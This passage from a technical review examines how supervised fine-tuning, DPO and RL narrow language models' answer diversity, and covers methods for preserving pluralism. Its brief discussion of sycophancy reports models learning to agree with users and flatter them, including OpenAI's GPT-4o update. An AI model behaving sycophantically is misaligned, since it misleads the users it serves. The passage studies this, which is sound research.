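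Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for these open models came from commercial assistants that had themselves been trained on preferences. A model that imitates their answers could learn to agree with users before it is trained on any preference pairs. The developers of those assistants don't publish their full training methods, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from that source.

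## Measuring whether answers have narrowed and which training stage did it

Some open models were already sycophantic before preference training, and their answers may have narrowed before it too. Some developers release a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can separate the effects of the stages by testing each copy, as they did for sycophancy. They give every copy the same prompts, collect many responses to each prompt, and measure how much the responses differ.

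### Wording, meaning and stance

Suppose a researcher wants to know how varied an assistant's advice is on whether to leave a job to write a novel. She asks the question 16 times in separate conversations, at the same sampling temperature, and compares the answers.

The simplest comparison counts distinct words and short word sequences. Longer answers contain more of these whatever their content, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, divide the count by the number expected in random text of the same length.

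Meaning is harder to count. Researchers usually have a separate model turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Then

semantic diversity = 1 − average similarity over all pairs of answers

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The researcher puts the similarities between K answers into a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ. These add up to one and show how the answers spread over separate directions of meaning. The score is

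Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when they have nothing in common. In a batch of four answers, three might advise saving up first and the fourth might advise resigning on Monday. If the embeddings of the first three are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. Semantic diversity is then 0.5, and the Vendi score is 1.75, slightly below 2 because one kind of advice is more common than the other.

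Neither number measures which side an answer takes. "Resign on Monday" and "Don't resign on Monday" share most of their words and would probably have similar embeddings. To detect contradictions, Karouzos and colleagues had a classifier estimate how likely each answer was to imply or contradict each of the others. Their score is 0 when the answers all imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another more than they agree. A more direct method is to name two opposing positions in advance and have an AI judge place each answer on a scale between them. But this method will miss answers that don't fit the scale, which may include distinctive ones.

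These measures can move in opposite directions. On prompts for short stories, one finished version of Olmo 3 scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but its semantic diversity was 0.20, compared with 0.54. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that training more than tripled the variety of the stories. The contradiction score hardly changed, at 1.12 compared with 1.16 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied wording to express much the same content. That is plausible, though a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase would also score low on wording. The contradiction score compares sentences in the same position in different stories, so it may pick up clashing details in stories with the same plot.

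### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Answers can become less varied because the model makes fewer mistakes. A model that gets a sum wrong half the time will usually give several different wrong answers, and removing them makes its answers more alike without taking away anything a user would want. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones.

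On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right about half the time and a finished Olmo 3 model about 93% of the time. Diversity across all responses fell from 0.172 to 0.051. Among correct responses alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remained. That share was more than 80% on a test of following precise instructions, but only about a tenth on HumanEval, a coding test that the base model mostly failed.

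Variety among correct answers can be useful even in mathematics. Developers often improve accuracy by sampling several solutions and taking the most common final answer. Two of the models Karouzos and colleagues tested each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct solutions. Voting this way over 16 samples raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception.

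Advice and fiction have no answer key, so errors are harder to separate from good answers, but some questions have many clearly valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose measuring the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model gives its users. In the two domains they tested, leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

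### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about where in training narrowing happens. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, story-writing and questions about contested values, with 16 responses per prompt.

The versions belong to three lines of training that begin with the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, while models in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO (the only stage that uses preference pairs) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

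The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level and averaged over the 15 tasks. For Think models, the researchers removed the written reasoning before measuring.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base level left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
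| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Measured by Vendi score, 16 responses from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 different answers, and 16 from either finished model to about 1.8. The researchers sampled every model at the same temperature, which lowered the base model's diversity by 11% compared with its recommended setting, so the loss of diversity is probably a little larger than the table shows.

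In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came from fine-tuning. The model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think imitating two such similar models narrowed its answers. Little variety was left for DPO to remove. DPO removed far more in the Instruct line, where it began with 62% of the base level and took away 23 percentage points, more than a third of what remained.

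However, fine-tuning in the Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. Diversity rose to 62% of the base level when the developers fine-tuned the model again on examples from a wider range of sources, then fell to 39% with DPO. The −38 in the table therefore combines a large loss with a partial recovery. Nobody can tell from these models how much diversity the Instruct data would have preserved if training had started from the base model, or whether DPO would have removed as much from a model that had never narrowed. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which makes it even harder to say why DPO had such different effects.

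DPO's effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, it removed 53 points on news summaries and 63 on a test of predicting a program's output, but only 9 on story-writing, 11 on PRISM (a set of conversations that includes contested topics) and 2 on WildBench (a set of varied user requests). Fine-tuning had already reduced variety to about half of the base level on stories and about a third on PRISM. People are most likely to want distinctive answers to prompts like these, and most of the loss on them came before DPO.

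Stories became much less varied as their quality improved. By Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to 6.9 different stories, while 16 from either finished model were equivalent to 2.6. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Like a rater comparing two jokes, the judge saw only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise repetition across the set. A base model is also easy to beat because it often fails to follow the request. The fine-tuned models already won 93% to 97% of comparisons before DPO, so DPO added at most a few percentage points.

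Models in the RL-Zero line kept nearly all their variety on stories but won only about half their comparisons with the base model, which isn't surprising because their training didn't reward good fiction. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model much, but these results don't show that developers could get the finished models' quality without the narrowing.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models reasoned in writing first. They report that variety didn't recover when they made the models answer directly. Their detailed results mostly agree, except on summaries of Reddit posts, where diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. Quality fell sharply on those summaries, with wins against reference summaries dropping from 38.2% to 12.5%, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

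Preference training is therefore one of several causes of narrowing, and on average it wasn't the largest in either line. It may also have narrowed answers indirectly, as with sycophancy, because other post-trained models wrote the fine-tuning examples and Olmo 3 could have copied their narrowness.

### Other model families

Olmo 3 is only one model family, tested at one size, and in another test DPO accounts for more of the narrowing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose at random in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the distance between the requested and actual proportions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

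For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore increased it by about the same amount. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and finished versions of Mistral-7B, whose developers describe fine-tuning it without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for this kind of failure. More training in general doesn't seem to cause it, because a Qwen model with further pretraining on large amounts of code did no worse than the original base model.

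Random choice is an artificial task, and a model can be bad at it and still offer varied advice. The result is interesting because the models hadn't lost the relevant information. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when Jang and colleagues asked it to make the choices one at a time, but 0.03 when they asked it to write out the proportions in a single reply.

Much of the earlier evidence concerned RLHF with a reward model. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that PPO reduced the variety of summaries, both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following.

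### Whether users can still get the other answer

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it. If an assistant usually gives secular condolences but will write a prayer when asked, a grieving user who wants one only has to add a sentence. Measuring variety on neutral prompts can't show whether the assistant changes its answer on request. Dierking and colleagues measured both variety on neutral prompts and response to such requests in the experiment that trained models towards one side of everyday dilemmas.

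The dilemmas cover six value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which gave 12 runs per model. They tried supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. For testing, they held back all questions about work and family, along with a third of the questions on every other topic.

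The researchers first asked the held-back questions neutrally and recorded how often the model chose the side it had been trained towards. They then stated one side as a principle and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

With supervised fine-tuning, models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. This held for both ends of all six dimensions, even when the original model leaned the other way. The models initially followed instructions to take either side very well, but this steerability declined as training continued. It also fell under DPO and RLHF, so any strong push in one direction reduces steerability, whether or not the training uses preference pairs.

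The models were trained only on multiple-choice questions, but the effects carried over to open-ended answers. Steerability lasted longer in these answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still write an argument for it, though further training weakened this ability too.

A model told to answer from a particular view can fail because it can't tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but gives the trained answer anyway. To distinguish these, Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked the model which of the two options expressed it. Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the right option. On a smaller number, it identified the right option but still didn't choose it when told to.

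They then took Llama 3.1 models whose steerability had dropped almost to zero and trained them briefly on the recognition questions. Recognition and steerability on held-back questions both rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. This suggests that developers can give an assistant a preferred default without making it unresponsive to other requests. The result doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two sets of prompts had similar wording and practice on one may have helped with the other.

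The result seems to conflict with GPT-4o's ability to describe proportions it couldn't reproduce. But Jang and colleagues tested a general assistant, while Dierking and colleagues pushed each model as far as they could towards one side of one kind of question. Training a deployed assistant on many aims at once, including following instructions, may keep it steerable.

### Sameness across companies

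*Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known comparison of finished assistants, used real users' open-ended requests. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, responses from the same model were barely distinguishable in nearly four out of five test cases. Models from different companies also gave similar responses. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 81%, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

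In the study's most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The study reports that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Among 2,150 responses that the original researchers shared, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

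This correction hardly makes the models look more original, because answers are more concentrated when 80% or 90% of them use one metaphor than when they split equally between two clusters. Many of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to list several metaphors per answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted only responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors fell from 6.23 to 1.86. However, time was an unusually narrow topic. Individual models varied less on it, by the original paper's measure, than on any of the 11 other topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the internet.

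Schaeffer and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the similarity figures. The original study treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject, some vocabulary and usually a format, so they will score as fairly similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

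Nobody in this dispute collected answers from people, so the figures show that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than human writers would. If you asked 750 people for a metaphor about time, many might also say a river.

The comparison also can't show which stage of training is responsible, because it covers only finished models. The Decoder reports that the original researchers suggested several possible causes, including shared training data, text generated by other models and similar alignment methods, but didn't test any of them. A phrase shared by two rival companies' models could easily have come from advertising copy in both pretraining sets.

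### Comparison with a web search

Models' answers can also be compared with web pages. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, later revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared 27 models with Google search results on 155 topics. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, which produced 1.7 million responses. A language model split these into about 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that implied one another.

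The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims by taking the exponential of the entropy. The Vendi score does the same, but they used each group's share of the claims instead of eigenvalues. If a model makes ten different claims equally often, the result is 10. If one claim accounts for 91% of the total and nine others for 1% each, it is about 1.65. A sample misses more rare claims when its source is varied, so Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples until each covered about the same share of what its source would eventually produce.

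*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) found that every model tested gave less varied information than the top 40 search results. GPT-5 had the smallest gap, at least 18.7% below Google. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers couldn't sample the web as thoroughly as they sampled the models.

Forty pages by many authors naturally contain more distinct claims than one model produces. But few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the comparison reflects what is available more than what a typical reader sees. The measure also counts false claims as well as true ones, so part of the web's advantage could be errors, much as part of a base model's variety in mathematics is.

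The models date from late 2022 to 2025, and in every family except Qwen, newer versions generally gave more varied information than older ones of similar size. Preference training was common throughout those years, so it evidently doesn't make each new model narrower than the last. Wright and colleagues didn't test what caused the improvement, which could have come from changes at any training stage. They also found that larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones, and that letting a model draw on search results usually increased variety.

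### Models that vary too much

Comparisons with people show that a trained model can also be more varied than it should be. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with human populations using a collision ratio. For survey questions, this is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A model with a ratio of 1 is as varied as the population, and one with a ratio of 2 effectively uses half as many answers.

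They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for an answer. Before any further training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than those of real people in the same group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, came close to the human level.

The results were different for code. The researchers had each model write 32 programs for each of more than 2,600 problems and compared their structure with that of solutions people had submitted. Both Gemma models were less varied than the human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied, with a ratio as low as 0.74. The same instruction-tuned model can therefore be too uniform on one task, as Qwen3.5-4B was on surveys, and too varied on another, as it was on code.

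In the coding comparison, the human solutions had all passed the problems' tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from programs that didn't work.

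## Keeping a range of answers: changes to data, reward, training and sampling

Answers can be too varied as well as too uniform, so a developer first has to decide what range of answers to keep. The right range differs between a tax question, a question about euthanasia and a request for a poem. The developer can then change the preference data, the reward, the training objective or the method of sampling from the finished model.

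### Three targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model could be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model covers all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

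Suppose 55% of users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would most like a prayer in reply, and 45% would most like condolences. An Overton response might offer condolences and mention that some people find comfort in prayer. A steerable model would write a prayer for a user who asked for one. A distributional model would send prayers to 55% of users and condolences to the rest without knowing who wanted which, so fewer people would get their favourite reply than if everyone were sent a prayer. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional target for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before paying real respondents.

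Factual questions with one correct answer don't need these methods, although users may still want the answer explained in different ways. Deciding which questions are factual is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, the myth that unused muscle turns into fat could count as reasonable. They allow developers to add further restrictions, and for factual questions developers should probably ignore how popular an answer is.

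For contested questions, an Overton response makes a good first reply because it gives the user several views. But it needs a long answer, and it can create false balance if a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one. It can also be bland, since few people object to a reply that lists every position without taking one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long conversational answers usually include a few perspectives already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to include several perspectives deliberately. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

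A single poem can't cover every reasonable response to a request for one. If the user knows what they want, the model only needs to be steerable. Otherwise, the aim is for repeated requests to produce varied poems. This resembles the distributional target, except that nobody knows how often a population would write each kind of goldfish poem.

Steerability is useful for nearly every kind of prompt once the user has given more detail. But someone has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and a broad label such as "religious" can produce a stereotype that religious people wouldn't recognise.

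### Data that record disagreement

Whichever target developers choose, they need data that contain the answers people want and show where people disagree. They can keep every label, including minority labels, along with an anonymous rater identifier and any background the rater agrees to share. Using that background as a model input reveals some of the hidden context.

The number of raters also matters. If the population splits 55–45, three raters will all agree 26% of the time, making the pair look uncontroversial. Five will all agree about 7% of the time, and ten only about 0.3% of the time. Ten raters will therefore almost always reveal the disagreement, though they still can't reliably show which side has the majority.

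For the PRISM dataset, a demographically balanced group of people talked to chatbots about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. Its candidate responses still varied too little, even though 21 models had written them. The researchers tried to use PRISM to teach models each of four values (traditional, secular, survival and self-expression) through prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, but none of these methods worked well.

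They then replaced those responses with sets that one model wrote in a single reply, after being told to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. All four methods learned the values much better from these sets than from the responses that 21 models had written independently.

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment (2025), contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 sets of responses, and raters explained their choice in 44% of cases. Many raters worked on several conversations, so researchers can study one person's tastes across topics.

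Using ten raters per prompt costs about three times as much as using three, so developers will probably reserve ten for prompts on which they expect disagreement. Widening the range of candidate answers restores only the kinds of answer the model produces when asked for diversity. Better data also don't change how a standard reward model combines the labels, which is still close to a Borda count.

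### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning changes what the reward model outputs. Instead of one score, Siththaranjan and colleagues have it estimate how much scores for the response would vary across the hidden context, such as different raters or different instructions. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The predicted chance that a rater chooses response a over response b is then

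P(a chosen) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The loss for a pair in which the rater chose a is −log P(a chosen). Suppose the prayer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while the condolences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The model predicts that 60% of raters will choose the prayer. An ordinary reward model could make the same prediction, but it couldn't show that opinions differ far more about the prayer than about the condolences.

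The other version gives each response a probability for every point on a fixed scale of scores, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. It then works out the chance that one response beats another by comparing every combination of their scores.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

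An r² near 1 means that the responses account for most of the variation in scores, and a low r² means that hidden context matters a lot. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both combined. The combined data should give a lower r², because each of its labels could follow either of two instructions.

The absolute values are less informative because they depend on which version is used. The version with a fixed scale gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets, so an r² of 0.53 could indicate mixed aims in one version and a single aim in the other. A rater's random errors also count as hidden context. The measure is most useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model, or for finding individual responses to examine more closely.

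Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the estimated spread to make the reward model cautious. They ranked each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated score distribution instead of the mean. With the fixed-scale version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model favoured the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The standard reward model favoured the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts and had 68.2% accuracy on helpfulness, so estimating the spread without using it in the ranking made the jailbreak results worse.

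The same caution would be bad for distinctive answers. In the grief example, the cautious score is about 0.03 for the condolences and −3.65 for the prayer, so the prayer loses despite its higher mean. Caution is sensible when people disagree about whether to explain how to make a weapon, but for a poem it penalises answers that some people love and others don't want. A developer would do better to treat a large spread as a reason to offer both versions or ask the user which they prefer.

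The spread is also hard to estimate accurately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained similar models on MultiPref, but these identified strong disagreement only somewhat better than chance. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show who wants which response.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

If developers know who rated what, they can fit a separate reward for each person. The obvious problem is that nobody provides enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, deal with this by having everyone share most of the model:

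r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y)

Here ψ(y) is a short list of features of the response, which the model learns from everybody's comparisons. θ_i is the list of weights person i gives those features. Suppose the features are religious content and warmth, and the prayer scores (1, 0.5) while the condolences score (0, 1). A user with weights (1, 1) gives the prayer 1.5 and the condolences 1. A user with weights (−2, 1) gives them −1.5 and 1. The model only has to learn two numbers for each new user.

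When even that takes too much data, the researchers sort people into clusters and fit one set of weights per cluster. This gives steadier estimates but a poorer fit for anyone unlike the rest of their cluster. They prove how much data each approach needs, assuming shared features can describe everyone's tastes.

They also suggest having raters divide 100% between the responses. A rater who barely prefers the couplets might answer 51–49, and one who loves them 95–5, so the label records how strong the preference is, which a forced choice does not. Raters may be tempted to exaggerate, so Park and colleagues design charges that make honest answers the best strategy. Such charges could work with paid contractors but would be awkward with the users of a free app.

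Personalised reward models could increase sycophancy, because a model fitted to one user's choices will also fit that user's preference for being agreed with. OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

A small calculation suggests that personal rewards would reduce sycophancy unevenly. Suppose 70% of users are indifferent between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them, while the other 30% choose agreement 80% of the time. Overall, users choose agreement 59% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, an assistant trained on a pooled reward would agree with every user about 97% of the time. With personal rewards, it would agree with the indifferent users 50% of the time and with the others almost every time, for an average of 65%. Personal rewards could therefore make an assistant less sycophantic overall,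 but it would still almost never correct the users who prefer agreement.

Park and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule this out, because it covers how accurately a developer can learn people's tastes, not whether those tastes are good for them. A sensible precaution is to personalise only the choice among reasonable answers and use the same reward for factual accuracy for everyone. For prompts with a known false belief, a developer could also add the agreement penalty from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with a separate value for each user.

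### Protecting the worst-off group, or replacing the score

Developers who want one assistant for everyone can fit a reward for each group and then combine the rewards. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a policy to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. Park and colleagues describe this as an egalitarian rule.

Suppose religious users value the prayer at 2, condolences at 1 and a list of practical tasks at 0, while other users value condolences at 2, the list at 1 and the prayer at 0. If the assistant always sends condolences, the religious group is worse off, with a value of 1. If it sends the prayer a third of the time and condolences otherwise, both groups average 1.33, the highest possible value for the worse-off group (leaving out the KL penalty). MaxMin can therefore bring back an answer that pooling had eliminated, and the result doesn't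 depend on the size of the groups.

MaxMin's result depends on where each group's scale begins. A developer could add 1 to all the non-religious group's scores without changing any predicted choice, but MaxMin would then send the prayer two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Using the rule therefore requires some outside reason for treating a score of 1 in one group as equal to a score of 1 in another. Someone must also decide what the groups are, and a small group with extreme tastes can greatly change the assistant's answers.

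Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other, avoids scores altogether. It uses a model that takes two responses and predicts which one a rater would choose. Without a KL penalty, this produces variety only when no single answer beats all the others. Suppose three equal groups of readers rank three goldfish poems as follows:

- couplets, free verse, haiku
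- free verse, haiku, couplets
- haiku, couplets, free verse

Couplets beat free verse by two groups to one, free verse beats haiku, and haiku beats couplets. The Nash policy writes each a third of the time. But if one poem beats both of the others by 55 to 45, the Nash policy writes only that one. The policy keeps majority favourites like the prayer from losing to a compromise, but it doesn't do the same for minority favourites. It also takes more computation than a standard reward model, because scoring a new response means comparing it with others.

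### Changing the penalty or the pairs

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to split the KL penalty into the part that spreads answers out (entropy) and the part that keeps them close to the reference model (cross-entropy). A developer can then give each its own weight:

reward + h × entropy − c × cross-entropy

The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(c/h) × exp(r(y)/h). Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, and raters prefer A by 55 to 45. The ordinary objective at β = 0.1 has h = c = 0.1 and gives A 98.5% of the time. Raising h to 1 while keeping c at 0.1 lowers A's share to 60%.

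That seems close to ideal, but language models can write more than two answers. Raising a probability to the power 0.1 turns one in ten billion into one in ten, so nonsense answers would take most of the probability from A and B. Setting h to 1 and c to zero gives Xiao and colleagues' matching objective, which had the same problem. In practice, c can't be much smaller than h, which limits how far this method can correct a lopsided reference model.

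Researchers have also tried replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested several with DPO and found that the usual penalty generally gave the best alignment but the least variety. GX-Chen and colleagues later proved that a forward KL penalty also tends to concentrate the policy under common settings, which suggests that changing the penalty alone won't be enough to preserve variety.

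Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change which responses go into the pairs. They ordinarily sample several responses, then label the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, which chooses a rare response from among the good ones and rejects a common response from among the poor ones. If seven of ten goldfish poems are tidy couplets and one of these has the top score of 1.3, ordinary selection chooses that poem. DivPO can choose the looser poem that scores 0.4, if 0.4 is above the quality threshold.

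The paper reports that this worked for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both on a fixed set of responses and on new ones that the model wrote during training. Training on new responses is a harder test because a model that becomes less varied also produces less varied training data. The method requires modest extra work, since it needs several samples per prompt and a way to measure rarity. But the quality threshold still depends on a reward model, and if that model favours familiar text, it may reject an original poem before anyone checks how rare it is. The measure of rarity also matters, because a model can score well on rare words by telling the same story with a larger vocabulary.

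Song lists related methods that give unusual answers more weight or directly reward novelty and surprise. Two newer papers let developers control how varied the answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with markers for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the dataset) exposes several correct ways of solving a problem so that reinforcement learning can train the model on all of them, and reports that this preserved variety in mathematics and coding.

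### Setting the mix of views

None of these methods lets a developer specify how often each view should appear. Stance-distribution matching does. Dierking and colleagues start with the ordinary RLHF objective and add a limit on how far the model's mix of views, p, may be from a target mix, q:

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

A hard limit is impractical during training, so they use a penalty with weight γ instead:

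expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ × KL(p ‖ q)

They prove that the best policy changes only how often each view appears. Among the responses that express one view, the proportions stay exactly as RLHF would have set them. The new mix is a compromise between the RLHF mix and the target:

p(view) ∝ p_RLHF(view)^(1−α) × q(view)^α, where α = γ / (β + γ)

In the 55–45 example at β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF produces A 88% of the time. If the target is 55–45 and γ is also 0.1, then α = 0.5 and A appears 75% of the time. Raising γ to 0.9 lowers that to 59%.

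The penalty also keeps a view from disappearing as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, a model trained with ordinary RLHF would give B about once in 500 million answers, but with γ = 0.1 it would still give B about 12% of the time.

To apply this, the developer needs one AI judge to identify the prompts that call for a mix of views and another to place each sampled response on a scale between two opposing positions. Estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples, so the researchers pool the responses to all the relevant prompts. They argue that the pooled mix is also the more natural target, because how often each view appears across the assistant's answers is what matters to users as a whole. But an assistant could then meet a 50–50 target by always favouring the individual on questions about work and the group on questions about family, so someone who asked only about work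 would see only one view.

Dierking and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings. They rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix on another. The model concentrated on the rewarded side as intended, and its mix on the other dimension moved closer to the target. They call this evaluation preliminary and leave for future work how to choose the target and whether the method keeps models steerable. A 50–50 target also creates false balance when the evidence clearly favours one side, because it trains the model to give the weaker answer half the time.

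### Teaching both sides

Steerability needs a different kind of training. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the model both sides of a conflict together. Each scenario comes with two opposing instructions, such as "take risks" and "avoid risks", and an answer that fits each. The loss is the sum of the usual imitation losses for the two answers, so each update accounts for both.

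Their smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, initially picked the fitting answer 48% of the time on one side of their value conflicts and 64% on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the weaker side alone raised its figure to 85% but lowered the other side's to 35%, a loss of steerability like the one Dierking and colleagues found. Paired training raised both, to 88% and 82%.

Much of that gain comes from having both sides in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same two-sided data reached 85% and 74%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, paired training averaged 88.9%, compared with 86.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 87.0% for DPO with both sides included. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without a new loss function. About 1,000 examples were enough for most of the improvement, but someone had to identify the conflicts and write a good answer for each side. These pairs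 also leave out answers that belong to neither side, such as taking two weeks of leave to test whether to become a novelist.

### Preserving variety from pretraining

Much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 happened before DPO, so changes to preference training can't undo all of it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address the earlier stage, arguing that fine-tuning should teach a model how to write about a subject without changing which subjects it tends to pick.

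One method adds short tags to each chunk of pretraining text, such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to write tags and then matching text. In fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss excludes the tags. The model therefore learns to write a good response for given tags, while the way it chooses tags stays mostly as it was after pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model writes its own tags first and then the story. In one example, the tags named Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, whereas a normally fine-tuned model wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean.

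The researchers labelled eight features of each story, including its location and genre, and averaged the entropy of the labels. A higher average means more variety.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored training | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
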